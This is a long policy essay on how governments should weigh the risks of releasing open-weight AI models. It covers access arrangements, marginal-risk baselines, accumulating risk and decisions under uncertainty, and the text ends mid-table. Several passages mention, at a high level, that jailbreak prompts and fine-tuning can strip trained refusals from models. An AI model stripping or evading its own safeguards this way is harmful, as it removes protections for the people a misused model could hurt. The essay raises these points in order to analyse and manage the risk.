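# How Policymakers Should Judge the Risks of Open AI Releases as Capabilities Advance

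## Open-weight models and the decision a government faces

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long chain of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer's software feeds the model examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

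Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays on computers that its developer or an approved host controls, and users reach it only through their services. An open release is the publication of a model's weights. Nobody can undo it, so a government that may want to restrict a release has to decide beforehand, often with little evidence.

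### Degrees of access

There are many arrangements between fully closed and fully open. At the closed end, people use a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's servers and get outputs back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. A developer can also give the weights only to vetted researchers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, counts this as a form of structured access, in which different people get different levels of access at different times. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, so that problems can be found while few people have the model.

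Open-weight models differ in what users may do with them and what users can see. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, publishes under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Other developers write their own narrower terms, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, regard as a growing trend. NTIA noted that licences forbidding harmful uses are hard to enforce. "Open source" properly means more than open weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps the term for releases that include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2. Most well-known open models fall short of that standard. Of the sixteen notable releases examined for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse,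 because a person can run and alter a model without seeing its training data.

Moonshot AI offered its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights then appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This staged release left twelve days between the two stages, which is enough time to run a set of capability tests but little else. NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

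### What the developer gives up

While a developer controls access, every request passes through servers that it or its host runs. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, search logs for signs of misuse, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who break the rules. If somebody gets around a safeguard, the developer can fix it for all users at once, and it can also switch the model off. These safeguards no longer apply when people run the weights on their own or rented machines, unless they add similar ones themselves.

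Trained refusals are different because they are part of the weights. If a developer trains a model to decline certain requests, a downloaded copy will decline them too. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, with far less skill, money and computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch. They can then share the altered copy, as NTIA pointed out, so one competent person can do the work for many others. Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some have weakened them by fine-tuning through the API. But closed models have more safeguards, and their developers can keep repairing them, which they can't do for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

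The remaining option is to make the model less capable of harm before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material lowered the score by much less than the rest of the new training raised it, and a determined user can try to train the missing skills back in.

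Recall fails for a simpler reason, which is that people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing copies after a website takes them down. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no central operator can stop them. Very large models are harder to run, however. At one byte per number, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer, and NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government can make a very large model harder to use by putting legal pressure on the data centres within its reach, but it still cannot get the copies back.

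In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). By December, a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, was publicly available and led the closed models. Officials could cut off access and later allow it again because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. No government could have done the same with Kimi K3 after July, because its weights were already public.

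Most of the benefits also come from this loss of control. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' or customers' data to an outside company. Developers can adapt a model to a language or an industry that its original makers neglected. The examples in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) include a Singaporean model for the languages of Southeast Asia and a system that finds defects in display panels, both built on Chinese open weights. People's Daily is Chinese state media with an interest in the story, but such uses are common and NTIA described similar ones. The company that makes a model can also benefit from releasing it. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in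 *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own hardware and so spread it further.

### What a government can do

A government has a range of measures between leaving developers alone and forbidding publication, and it can combine them.

- Permit open releases, or promote them. Promotion can take the form of subsidies or of rules that favour open models in public purchasing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to promise payment in advance to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety.
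- Require tests before release. The results might lead officials to block the release, to ask for changes, or only to warn those who will have to deal with the consequences. The US framework of August 2026 provides for voluntary tests of closed models with leading hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, as Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported.
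- Stage access. The developer would have to offer the model through an API, or to selected users, for a fixed period before publishing the weights.
- License. Developers would need official approval to publish weights, or companies would need it to receive them. At the far end of this lies a ban on publication, which Washington debated in the summer of 2026 and declined, according to Mozilla.
- Control exports. A file on a public website is available in every country, so an export control on weights works as a control on publishing them at all. China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert note that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology.
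- Bind hosting platforms. The law could oblige sites like Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out computing power, to refuse certain models, remove them on request or check who is downloading them. This would do most against large models and least against small ones that people can swap among themselves.
- Act further down the line. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they ask for, and governments can help hospitals and utilities to repair vulnerable software sooner. Such measures protect against misuse of any model, including those already published and those from abroad.

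Governments can also put pressure on a model's users when they have no power over its developer. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order excluding DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian purchasing. The administration has discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

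Restrictions on publication have drawbacks however well they work. Fewer outsiders can examine the models, safety research slows, and investment and talent may move to countries with looser rules. NTIA listed these drawbacks and added that the risks will remain, whatever the United States does, unless other countries able to build such models also restrict them. It expected narrow restrictions to do less harm than broad ones. But a narrow rule needs a good criterion. People make sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, with open models well under the 10 billion weights at which NTIA's analysis began, and a rule that starts at that size would not cover those models.

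### The NTIA report of July 2024

The fullest official attempt to weigh these options is a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, called for the report to cover the benefits, risks and implications of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term refers to large general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. NTIA took comments from companies, universities and civil society groups before publishing the report.

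NTIA compared three broad options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if the results justified it.

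Timing was part of the difficulty, and it still is. Most research on what open models can do uses models that are already public, so it provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what the next release will add. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the report is now a historical document. Its conclusion was about the evidence available in mid-2024, so it would be a mistake to read it as clearance for the models of 2026.

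### The position in December 2026

When NTIA published its report, the leading open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Chinese models have since taken the lead. Hedlin observed in September 2026 that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among open-weight models on 3 December, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on one general index. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon (2026) had introduced it on 1 December, with the weights free to download. Chinese models are also the most widely used, with 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, according to figures cited by Xinhua. A rule that binds only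 American developers would therefore not cover the most capable open-weight model or most of its closest rivals. The US government can still influence who hosts and buys Chinese models in the United States, and it can strengthen defences, but Chinese companies and the Chinese government decide whether to make the weights public.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory sets out what must be true for a release to add to the harm that would have happened anyway. Capability tests measure what a model can do on fixed tasks and how far it trails the closed models that people can already use. In misuse experiments, testers remove a model's safeguards and train it for harmful work, or compare how volunteers do on a difficult task with and without a model. Observation after release covers how people use published models, for crime and abuse as well as for research and business. The record of past restrictions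 shows which developers and users the rules reached and how others got around them.

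## Marginal risk: what a release adds, and compared with what

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds compared with a baseline, the situation without the release. Someone who writes fraudulent emails with a new open-weight model might otherwise have used a closed model, an older open one or no AI at all. Withholding the new model would have prevented only part of the harm, and perhaps none. A government that blocks a release can prevent no more than the harm the release would add, even if people would have done much more harm with the model.

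The idea won support early. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that grew out of a summit of governments in 2023, described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged in this way. Those who sent comments to NTIA generally agreed, from Meta and Microsoft to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights introduce beyond what comes from closed models or from other technology. It counted a risk or benefit only if it met three conditions:

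- It is larger when the weights are public than when they are not.
- It is larger than what comes from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small or specialised to fall under the executive order.
- It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with published weights.

The third condition exists because nobody can undo a release. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. But under NTIA's own three conditions, such a release would add little or no marginal risk, so the warning needs a justification other than the marginal risk test.

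### The method in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the best-known version of the method, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, but the method favours neither side. An analyst works through one kind of misuse at a time.

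1. Name the threat and the actor: what harm, by what route, and at whose hands. A lone hacker and a government agency have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences.
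5. Judge how easily people could build new defences or strengthen old ones, including with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that risk assessments routinely leave the threat actor vague, and proposed describing each actor by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that explains basic laboratory technique may help a newcomer a great deal and a trained biologist hardly at all, so a test has no clear result unless it specifies the actor.

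Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 such images of women. With open image models, users could also fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared that model, people with no expertise could use it. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, so there was little prospect of stopping their spread, though websites could still remove the images and the models tailored to make them. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences hard to build.

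The second was the automated search for flaws in software. Skilled attackers already had tools for this, and defenders used the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. In February 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that attackers had automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They stated under the sixth step that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions need checking again, and nobody should apply the 2024 finding to current models. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang notes, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved most of the tasks on its maker's hacking test.

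The same authors also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had added to the risk. Their incompleteness also explained some of the disagreements in the field. One group could show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another pointed out, also correctly, that the same information was on the internet. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline.

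Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of, and that it provides no way to weigh the added risks against the added benefits or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. A government deciding about a release needs that comparison as well.

### The formula

The steps fit a simple formula, to which one can add the missing benefits. For each harm *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of the harm with the release, *q*ᵢ its probability in the baseline, and *h*ᵢ its size. Then

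added risk = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *h*ᵢ

where Σ means that the analyst works out the product for every harm and adds up the results. The release does more good than harm if the added benefits exceed the added risk. Some terms in the sum can be negative, because a release may also help defenders and so make a harm less likely.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do it. Analysts break a harm scenario into several parameters. They first estimate each parameter for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. Then they estimate how the use of language models would change it. The difference between the two resulting risk estimates is the marginal risk of language models as a whole. To get the marginal risk of one release, they would have to include existing models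 in the baseline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crime takes three steps: making a workable plan, obtaining materials and carrying out the plan. With web search alone, 20% of those who try it make a workable plan, 25% of these get the materials, and 20% of those carry out the plan, which gives 1 success per 100 attempts. Existing open models help with planning and raise the first figure to 30%, which gives 1.5 successes per 100. A new model would raise it to 32%, which gives 1.6. The release would therefore add 0.1 successes per 100 attempts compared with existing open models, and 0.6 compared with web search alone.

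Suppose there are 10,000 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage. Releasing the same model then adds either 10 successes and $10 million of harm a year, or 60 successes and $60 million, depending on the baseline.

Benefits need to be measured from the same baseline as risks. A hospital that could already run an older open model gains only the new model's improvement over it. Suppose the new model brings benefits worth $8 million a year beyond those of existing open models, and $90 million beyond those of web search. Compared with existing models, the release does slightly more harm than good ($10 million against $8 million). Compared with web search, it appears to do more good than harm ($90 million against $60 million), but existing models already provide most of that benefit and would continue to do so without the release. An advocate who compares the $90 million benefit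 with the $10 million harm is mixing baselines, as is an opponent who compares the $8 million benefit with the $60 million harm.

The example also shows why the success rate alone is not enough. If 1,000 more people try because the tool is easier, there will be 176 successes a year instead of 150, so the release adds 26 rather than 10. Much of the trouble with the sexual images was that the models brought in people who could never have made them with Photoshop. A model might also make each success more damaging, which would change *h* as well as *p*.

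Defences act on the same chain. If suppliers began screening customers and halved the share who obtain the materials, the success rate with the new model would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 per 100, lower than with web search alone. The fifth step matters because total risk can still fall after a release if better defences remove more risk than the release adds.

### Choosing the baseline

With two more invented figures, the same release gives four different answers.

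| Baseline | Successes per 100 attempts without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Web search and guarded closed models | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| All of these and existing open models | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| All of these and a rival's equally capable open model | 1.6 | 0.0 |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline for marginal risk, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Two companies could therefore both report a "small marginal risk" while measuring it against different baselines.

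Web search is the natural baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed a risk. Amazon's February 2025 safety policy used a similar baseline, considering the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. A web search baseline is less useful for deciding about a single release, because it also counts the effect of models that are already public. In the example, those models account for 0.5 of the 0.6, and blocking the new model would not remove that 0.5.

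A comparison with closed models has to account for how well their safeguards work in practice. Suppose the best closed model would raise the success rate to 2.0 per 100 if it answered everything, but only one in five would-be criminals can get round its safeguards. The other four are left with web search, which gives a rate of 1.0, so the average is 1.2. An analyst who ignored the safeguards would compare the new open model's 1.6 with 2.0 and conclude that the release added nothing. One who assumed the safeguards were perfect would compare it with 1.0 and overstate what the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues warned against the second mistake in particular, because the safeguards on closed models often fail. When OpenAI's researchers assessed the company's open model gpt-oss, they used a version of its closed model o3 that had no refusals as a baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks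 of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this version as an upper bound on what a determined person could get out of o3. This is a generous baseline, so the marginal risk of an open release will tend to look small against it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also compares open models with closed ones, and reserves the most intensive testing and auditing for open releases that are more capable. This would miss much of the added risk, because an open model that trails the best closed models can still be far ahead of anything else that people can run without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, trails the best closed models and would not have received the strictest scrutiny.

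The best starting point for judging a single release is what hostile users could get without it, which usually means the existing open models. This baseline changes with each release. Amazon's Ergo, for instance, came out after the higher-ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it probably added little to what hostile users could do. This isn't certain, because the ranking is based on a general index that doesn't measure skill at any particular crime, and a weaker model may be cheaper to run or easier to alter. Testers also have to treat the models alike. If they train only the new model for harmful work, some of the difference in results will come from that training.

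The last row of the table relies on a forecast. If a foreign developer is about to publish an equally capable model, blocking the domestic one only delays the harm. In the example, a three-month delay would prevent 2.5 of the 10 additional successes a year. But if the rival has only an even chance of publishing in three months, and otherwise will not publish within the year, blocking the release would prevent 6.25 successes on average in the first year. A government that argues a rival will publish anyway should therefore give the probability and the date it is assuming.

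AI companies have made a similar argument about their own safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, found that at least six of thirteen published safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models, openly or by implication. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

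Williams and colleagues pointed out that a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would find the two no more useful together than either is alone. They thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models have different strengths. The risk of accidents also depends on how widely models are used, since bad medical advice, for instance, does more harm as more people use the models that give it. Even a true zero in the last row is therefore rare.

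When governments reason this way, their forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If two countries each treat the other's release as inevitable, both will conclude that their own release adds no risk, and both will publish. Each country's forecast then comes true partly because the other country acted on its own forecast.

### How small additions become a large one

Suppose developers publish ten open-weight models in turn, and each raises the success rate by 0.1 per 100 over the one before. Regulators compare each model with the existing open models and find the addition negligible. After the tenth release, the rate has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 per 100, or 100 more successes a year, although no one approved an increase of that size.

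The main objection to the marginal test is that small increases in risk can add up, and some of the people who raise it use the test themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second in its series, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is more guarded than the first. It describes marginal risk as one possible approach, and warns that marginal risk is complex to estimate and that small increases can compound into a substantial one even if each appears acceptable. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss added little to the risk, but they still wrote that developers of open models should consider absolute risk too, since a series of releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". Their warning is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was relying on the marginal comparison to justify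 its own release.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that small increases in risk add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by 10%. A company whose next step looks too large can also split it into several smaller ones. In the post's example, a developer with a model that would add 0.5 could publish five versions that add 0.1 each.

If each of the ten releases does more good than harm, so do all ten together, and a large total harm is no reason to regret them. This argument fails in three situations, all of them likely.

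The first is that regulators call the risk negligible and never weigh the benefits. They then accept the 0.1 because it is small, whether or not anyone gained from it.

Small increases in risk are also hard to measure. Distinguishing a success rate of 1.6% from one of 1.5% would take about 240,000 attempts in each group by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Distinguishing 1.6% from 1.0% would take about 5,600. No human trial comes close to the larger number. Well-run studies could therefore find "no significant difference" for ten releases in a row while the success rate rose from 1.5% to 2.5%. The outcome then depends largely on whether the developer or the government has the burden of proof.

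Finally, harm may grow faster than the number of incidents. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which could overwhelm the police who investigate such material. Suppose the police can investigate 200 cases a year, there are already 150, and each release adds 10. The police keep up through the fifth release. After the sixth, some criminals go free, which may encourage others. An analyst who used a fixed *h* would miss that the sixth release does more damage than the first.

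Adding up the releases can also overstate the total risk. In the example, each model improves on the last. If ten developers published equally capable models at the same time, the first would add 0.1 and the others very little. *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges in a footnote that when several projects could each cause the same disaster, their risks partly overlap. A reader of the post worked out a case about building dangerous AI, not publishing weights. Three developers are each 80% likely to build a system that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that was already unacceptable.

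Williams and colleagues found a legal parallel in the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine. Some courts hold all five liable anyway, because the usual test of causation would excuse everyone. Meta's safety policy of February 2025 used a test like the usual one, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Once two similar models exist, both may fail to meet that condition.

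Other industries do use marginal comparisons. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the total risk doesn't rise, whereas people still have all the earlier open-weight models after a new one is released.

### Freezing the baseline, capping the total, or both

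One way to stop the drift is to freeze the baseline at a date, such as the end of 2022. Every release is then judged on its full increase over web search. In the example, the first of the ten new models scores 0.6, the second 0.7 and so on. If the government sets the limit at 1.0, the fifth model just passes and the sixth fails. Developers can no longer stay under the limit by splitting a release into smaller steps, and the differences from the baseline are large enough to measure with fewer participants.

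A frozen baseline causes problems later. The sixth model fails because of what the first five added, and blocking it prevents only 10 successes a year. If a model with a score of 1.1 is already public, perhaps from abroad, the rule would also forbid an equally capable domestic one that adds no risk and may bring benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold back careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a moving one invites "risk creep". The Forum did not choose between them. A frozen baseline also becomes harder to reconstruct each year, as search engines add AI answers and fewer people work without AI. Regulators should freeze only the tools available to attackers and keep the defences up to date, because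 otherwise they would attribute to a release harm that better defences now prevent.

A cap on total risk deals with accumulation directly. The government decides how much of a harm it will tolerate from all sources, for example 200 successes a year because the police can handle no more, and acts when the total approaches that number. Safety engineers already set the limit first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations following the established standards set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks. They may adopt goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

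A cap on total risk requires someone to measure that risk. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is harder to quantify than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. A cap is workable for common crimes with good records, but an estimate for a biological attack might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Someone also has to set the cap. Companies have begun to write down how much risk they will accept, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check those decisions before a release.

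A cap also creates an allocation problem. If the total may rise by only 0.5, the first five developers use up the allowance and the sixth gets nothing, which rewards rushing. Foreign releases count towards the total whether or not the government has any say in them. Once the total exceeds the cap, refusing further releases cannot bring it down, because the published weights remain in use, so the government has to reduce the risk in some other way. *marginal risk is bs* raises a weaker version, a limit on how fast the risk may grow, though its author had not seen anyone propose one. A limit of 0.3 a year would give defenders time to catch up, but the risk could still grow indefinitely if they did not.

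The most defensible approach is to use both tests. The marginal test, with existing open models as the baseline, shows what blocking a particular release would achieve. The total shows whether the overall level of risk is acceptable. The case for restriction is strongest when a release adds a lot of risk and the total is near the cap. When both are low, there is little reason to interfere. A large addition to a low total calls for a closer look at the benefits and at how soon defences could catch up. Using both tests takes more work, since regulators must keep two sets of estimates and publish the baseline behind each. It also gives developers less certainty, because a release that would have passed in spring may fail in autumn even if the model itself has not changed.

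A small addition to risk is awkward to judge when the total is already too high. NTIA's warning about equally unsafe systems applies here, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In the example, there are 250 successes a year after ten releases. Blocking an eleventh release would prevent 10 additional successes a year. Supplier screening that halved the share of criminals who obtain the materials would prevent 125, including some committed with models that nobody can recall.

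## Deciding under uncertainty: fixed courses and their alternatives

A government that compares a release's added risk with a cap on total risk needs estimates of both, and nobody has reliable ones for the gravest harms. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it can usually estimate its losses from records of past fires and the cost of a house. Nobody has such records for biological attacks planned with open-weight models. People also disagree about whether some effects of open models, such as the help they give to foreign companies, are good or bad.

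### Why NTIA gave no overall verdict

NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the July 2024 report, explains that the agency would not say whether open models add more risk or more benefit overall because models were changing too fast to extrapolate from what they could do at the time.

Even with perfect forecasts of capability, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify, according to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Much depends on how people use a model. A laboratory test can show that a model makes convincing fake videos, but not that schoolchildren will make them of their classmates. Similarly, early enthusiasts for the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely.

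The separate trade-offs were just as unclear. NTIA could not tell whether open weights help safety research more than misuse, or attackers more than defenders, and it had no agreed way to weigh any of this against sexual images of children. It expected openness to increase both benefits and risks, since more people can find new uses for a model, but the difference between them remained unknown. If, for example, the benefits lie between 50 and 150 and the harms between 40 and 160, the net effect could be anything from a loss of 110 to a gain of 110.

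A government can manage without an overall verdict, because it decides about particular releases and measures. But it needs a way to record effects it can't yet classify.

### Beneficial, risky and ambiguous effects

Policymakers can classify each effect of a release as beneficial, risky or ambiguous, and note the evidence and who is affected. An effect is ambiguous if nobody knows whether it will help or harm, or if people agree on what it will do but not on whether that is good. NTIA warned that sorting uncertain futures into benefits and harms can imply confidence "that does not exist", and the ambiguous category avoids this.

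| Effect of a release | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals run a model without sending patients' data to an outside company | Beneficial | Patients and hospitals gain, and hardly anyone loses |
| People make sexual images of others without their consent | Risky | Hardly anyone disputes the harm |
| More people can search software for flaws | Ambiguous (facts) | Attackers and defenders both gain, and the balance is in dispute |
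| Companies in rival countries build on the model | Ambiguous (values) | Those countries gain, and some governments count this as a loss |
| Users can train away a developer's refusals | Ambiguous (both) | The same methods remove political censorship and protection against misuse |

What to do about an ambiguous entry depends on why it is ambiguous. Research can help settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model, but whether Washington should count a Chinese company's progress as a harm is a political choice that officials should make openly. NTIA recommended wide participation in such choices and repeated review of the values behind them.

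An analyst who records an ambiguous effect as zero hides the possibility of both serious damage and real gain. The effect on software security, for example, could be anything from a loss of 30 to a gain of 20. It often helps to split such an entry by who is affected. A bank with a large security team may find and repair its flaws sooner with a new model, while a small clinic with old equipment may only become easier to attack. If the analyst lists the bank's gain as beneficial and the clinic's exposure as risky, the government can see that it should help clinics with repairs whether or not it restricts the model.

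Officials could misuse the third category by putting every awkward effect into it and postponing the decision. To prevent this, they should record for each ambiguous entry what finding, or whose decision, would move it to another category.

### How a fixed course fails

A permanent rule would avoid repeated arguments about uncertain risks. A rule that always permits open releases works well until a developer publishes a model that lets ordinary criminals do enormous damage. The government can then change the rule for later models, but the change won't affect the one already published. The government will also be unprepared. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warned that a hands-off course would limit the government's ability to understand the risks and develop measures against them. The best open-weight model now trails the best closed ones by about three months, and hiring specialists, arranging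 access to models and drafting rules takes much longer than that.

A permanent line above which all models must stay closed will be too strict for some models and too loose for others. The 2023 executive order drew its line at tens of billions of weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, beat the older Llama 2, with 70 billion, on a number of tests. Some AI tools for designing proteins and DNA have only a few hundred million weights. A line drawn by size therefore lets through small models that may be dangerous.

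It also holds back models that have become safer to publish. Thinking Machines, an American company that recently released the open-weight model Inkling, observes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a model withheld today can become less risky as its surroundings change. Once companies have repaired the flaws a model could exploit, its skill at exploiting them matters less. A threshold based on test scores has the same weakness, because how dangerous a model with a given score is depends on the state of the defences.

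A ban also cuts off evidence about the models it covers. According to Thinking Machines, researchers know that trained refusals are shallow, largely confined to the first few words of an answer, because they could study open weights directly. In 2024, NTIA gave the loss of such evidence as a reason not to prohibit releases.

Wrongly allowing open release is harder to correct than wrongly banning it, but lifting a ban doesn't undo all its effects. Researchers who moved abroad may stay there, and companies that built their products on a closed model may find it expensive to switch. NTIA advised the government to keep the option of restricting open weights later. Economists have a method for estimating what such an option is worth.

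### The value of waiting

The method comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, and so justify restricting it to some extent. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a government that can either preserve a forest or clear it for farmland, and knows the value of the crops but not of the forest. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government preserves it now, it can still clear it after learning more. A conventional analysis compares clearing now with preserving forever, and leaves out the option of waiting for more information.

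Publishing weights, like clearing a forest, is hard to undo. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes a permanent loss of 100. A free test that takes one period will show for certain whether it is dangerous.

- Release now: 10 + 10 − (20% × 100) = 0
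- Refuse for good: 0
- Wait, and release only if the model passes: 80% × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up the benefit of 10 in the first period. It also has a one-in-five chance of avoiding a net loss of 90 in the second (the loss of 100 less the benefit of 10), which is worth 18 on average, so waiting is better by 8 on average.

The result depends on what the government learns and on what others do in the meantime. In each row below, releasing now is still worth 0, the tests never fail a safe model, and the values include the effects of a rival's release.

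| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
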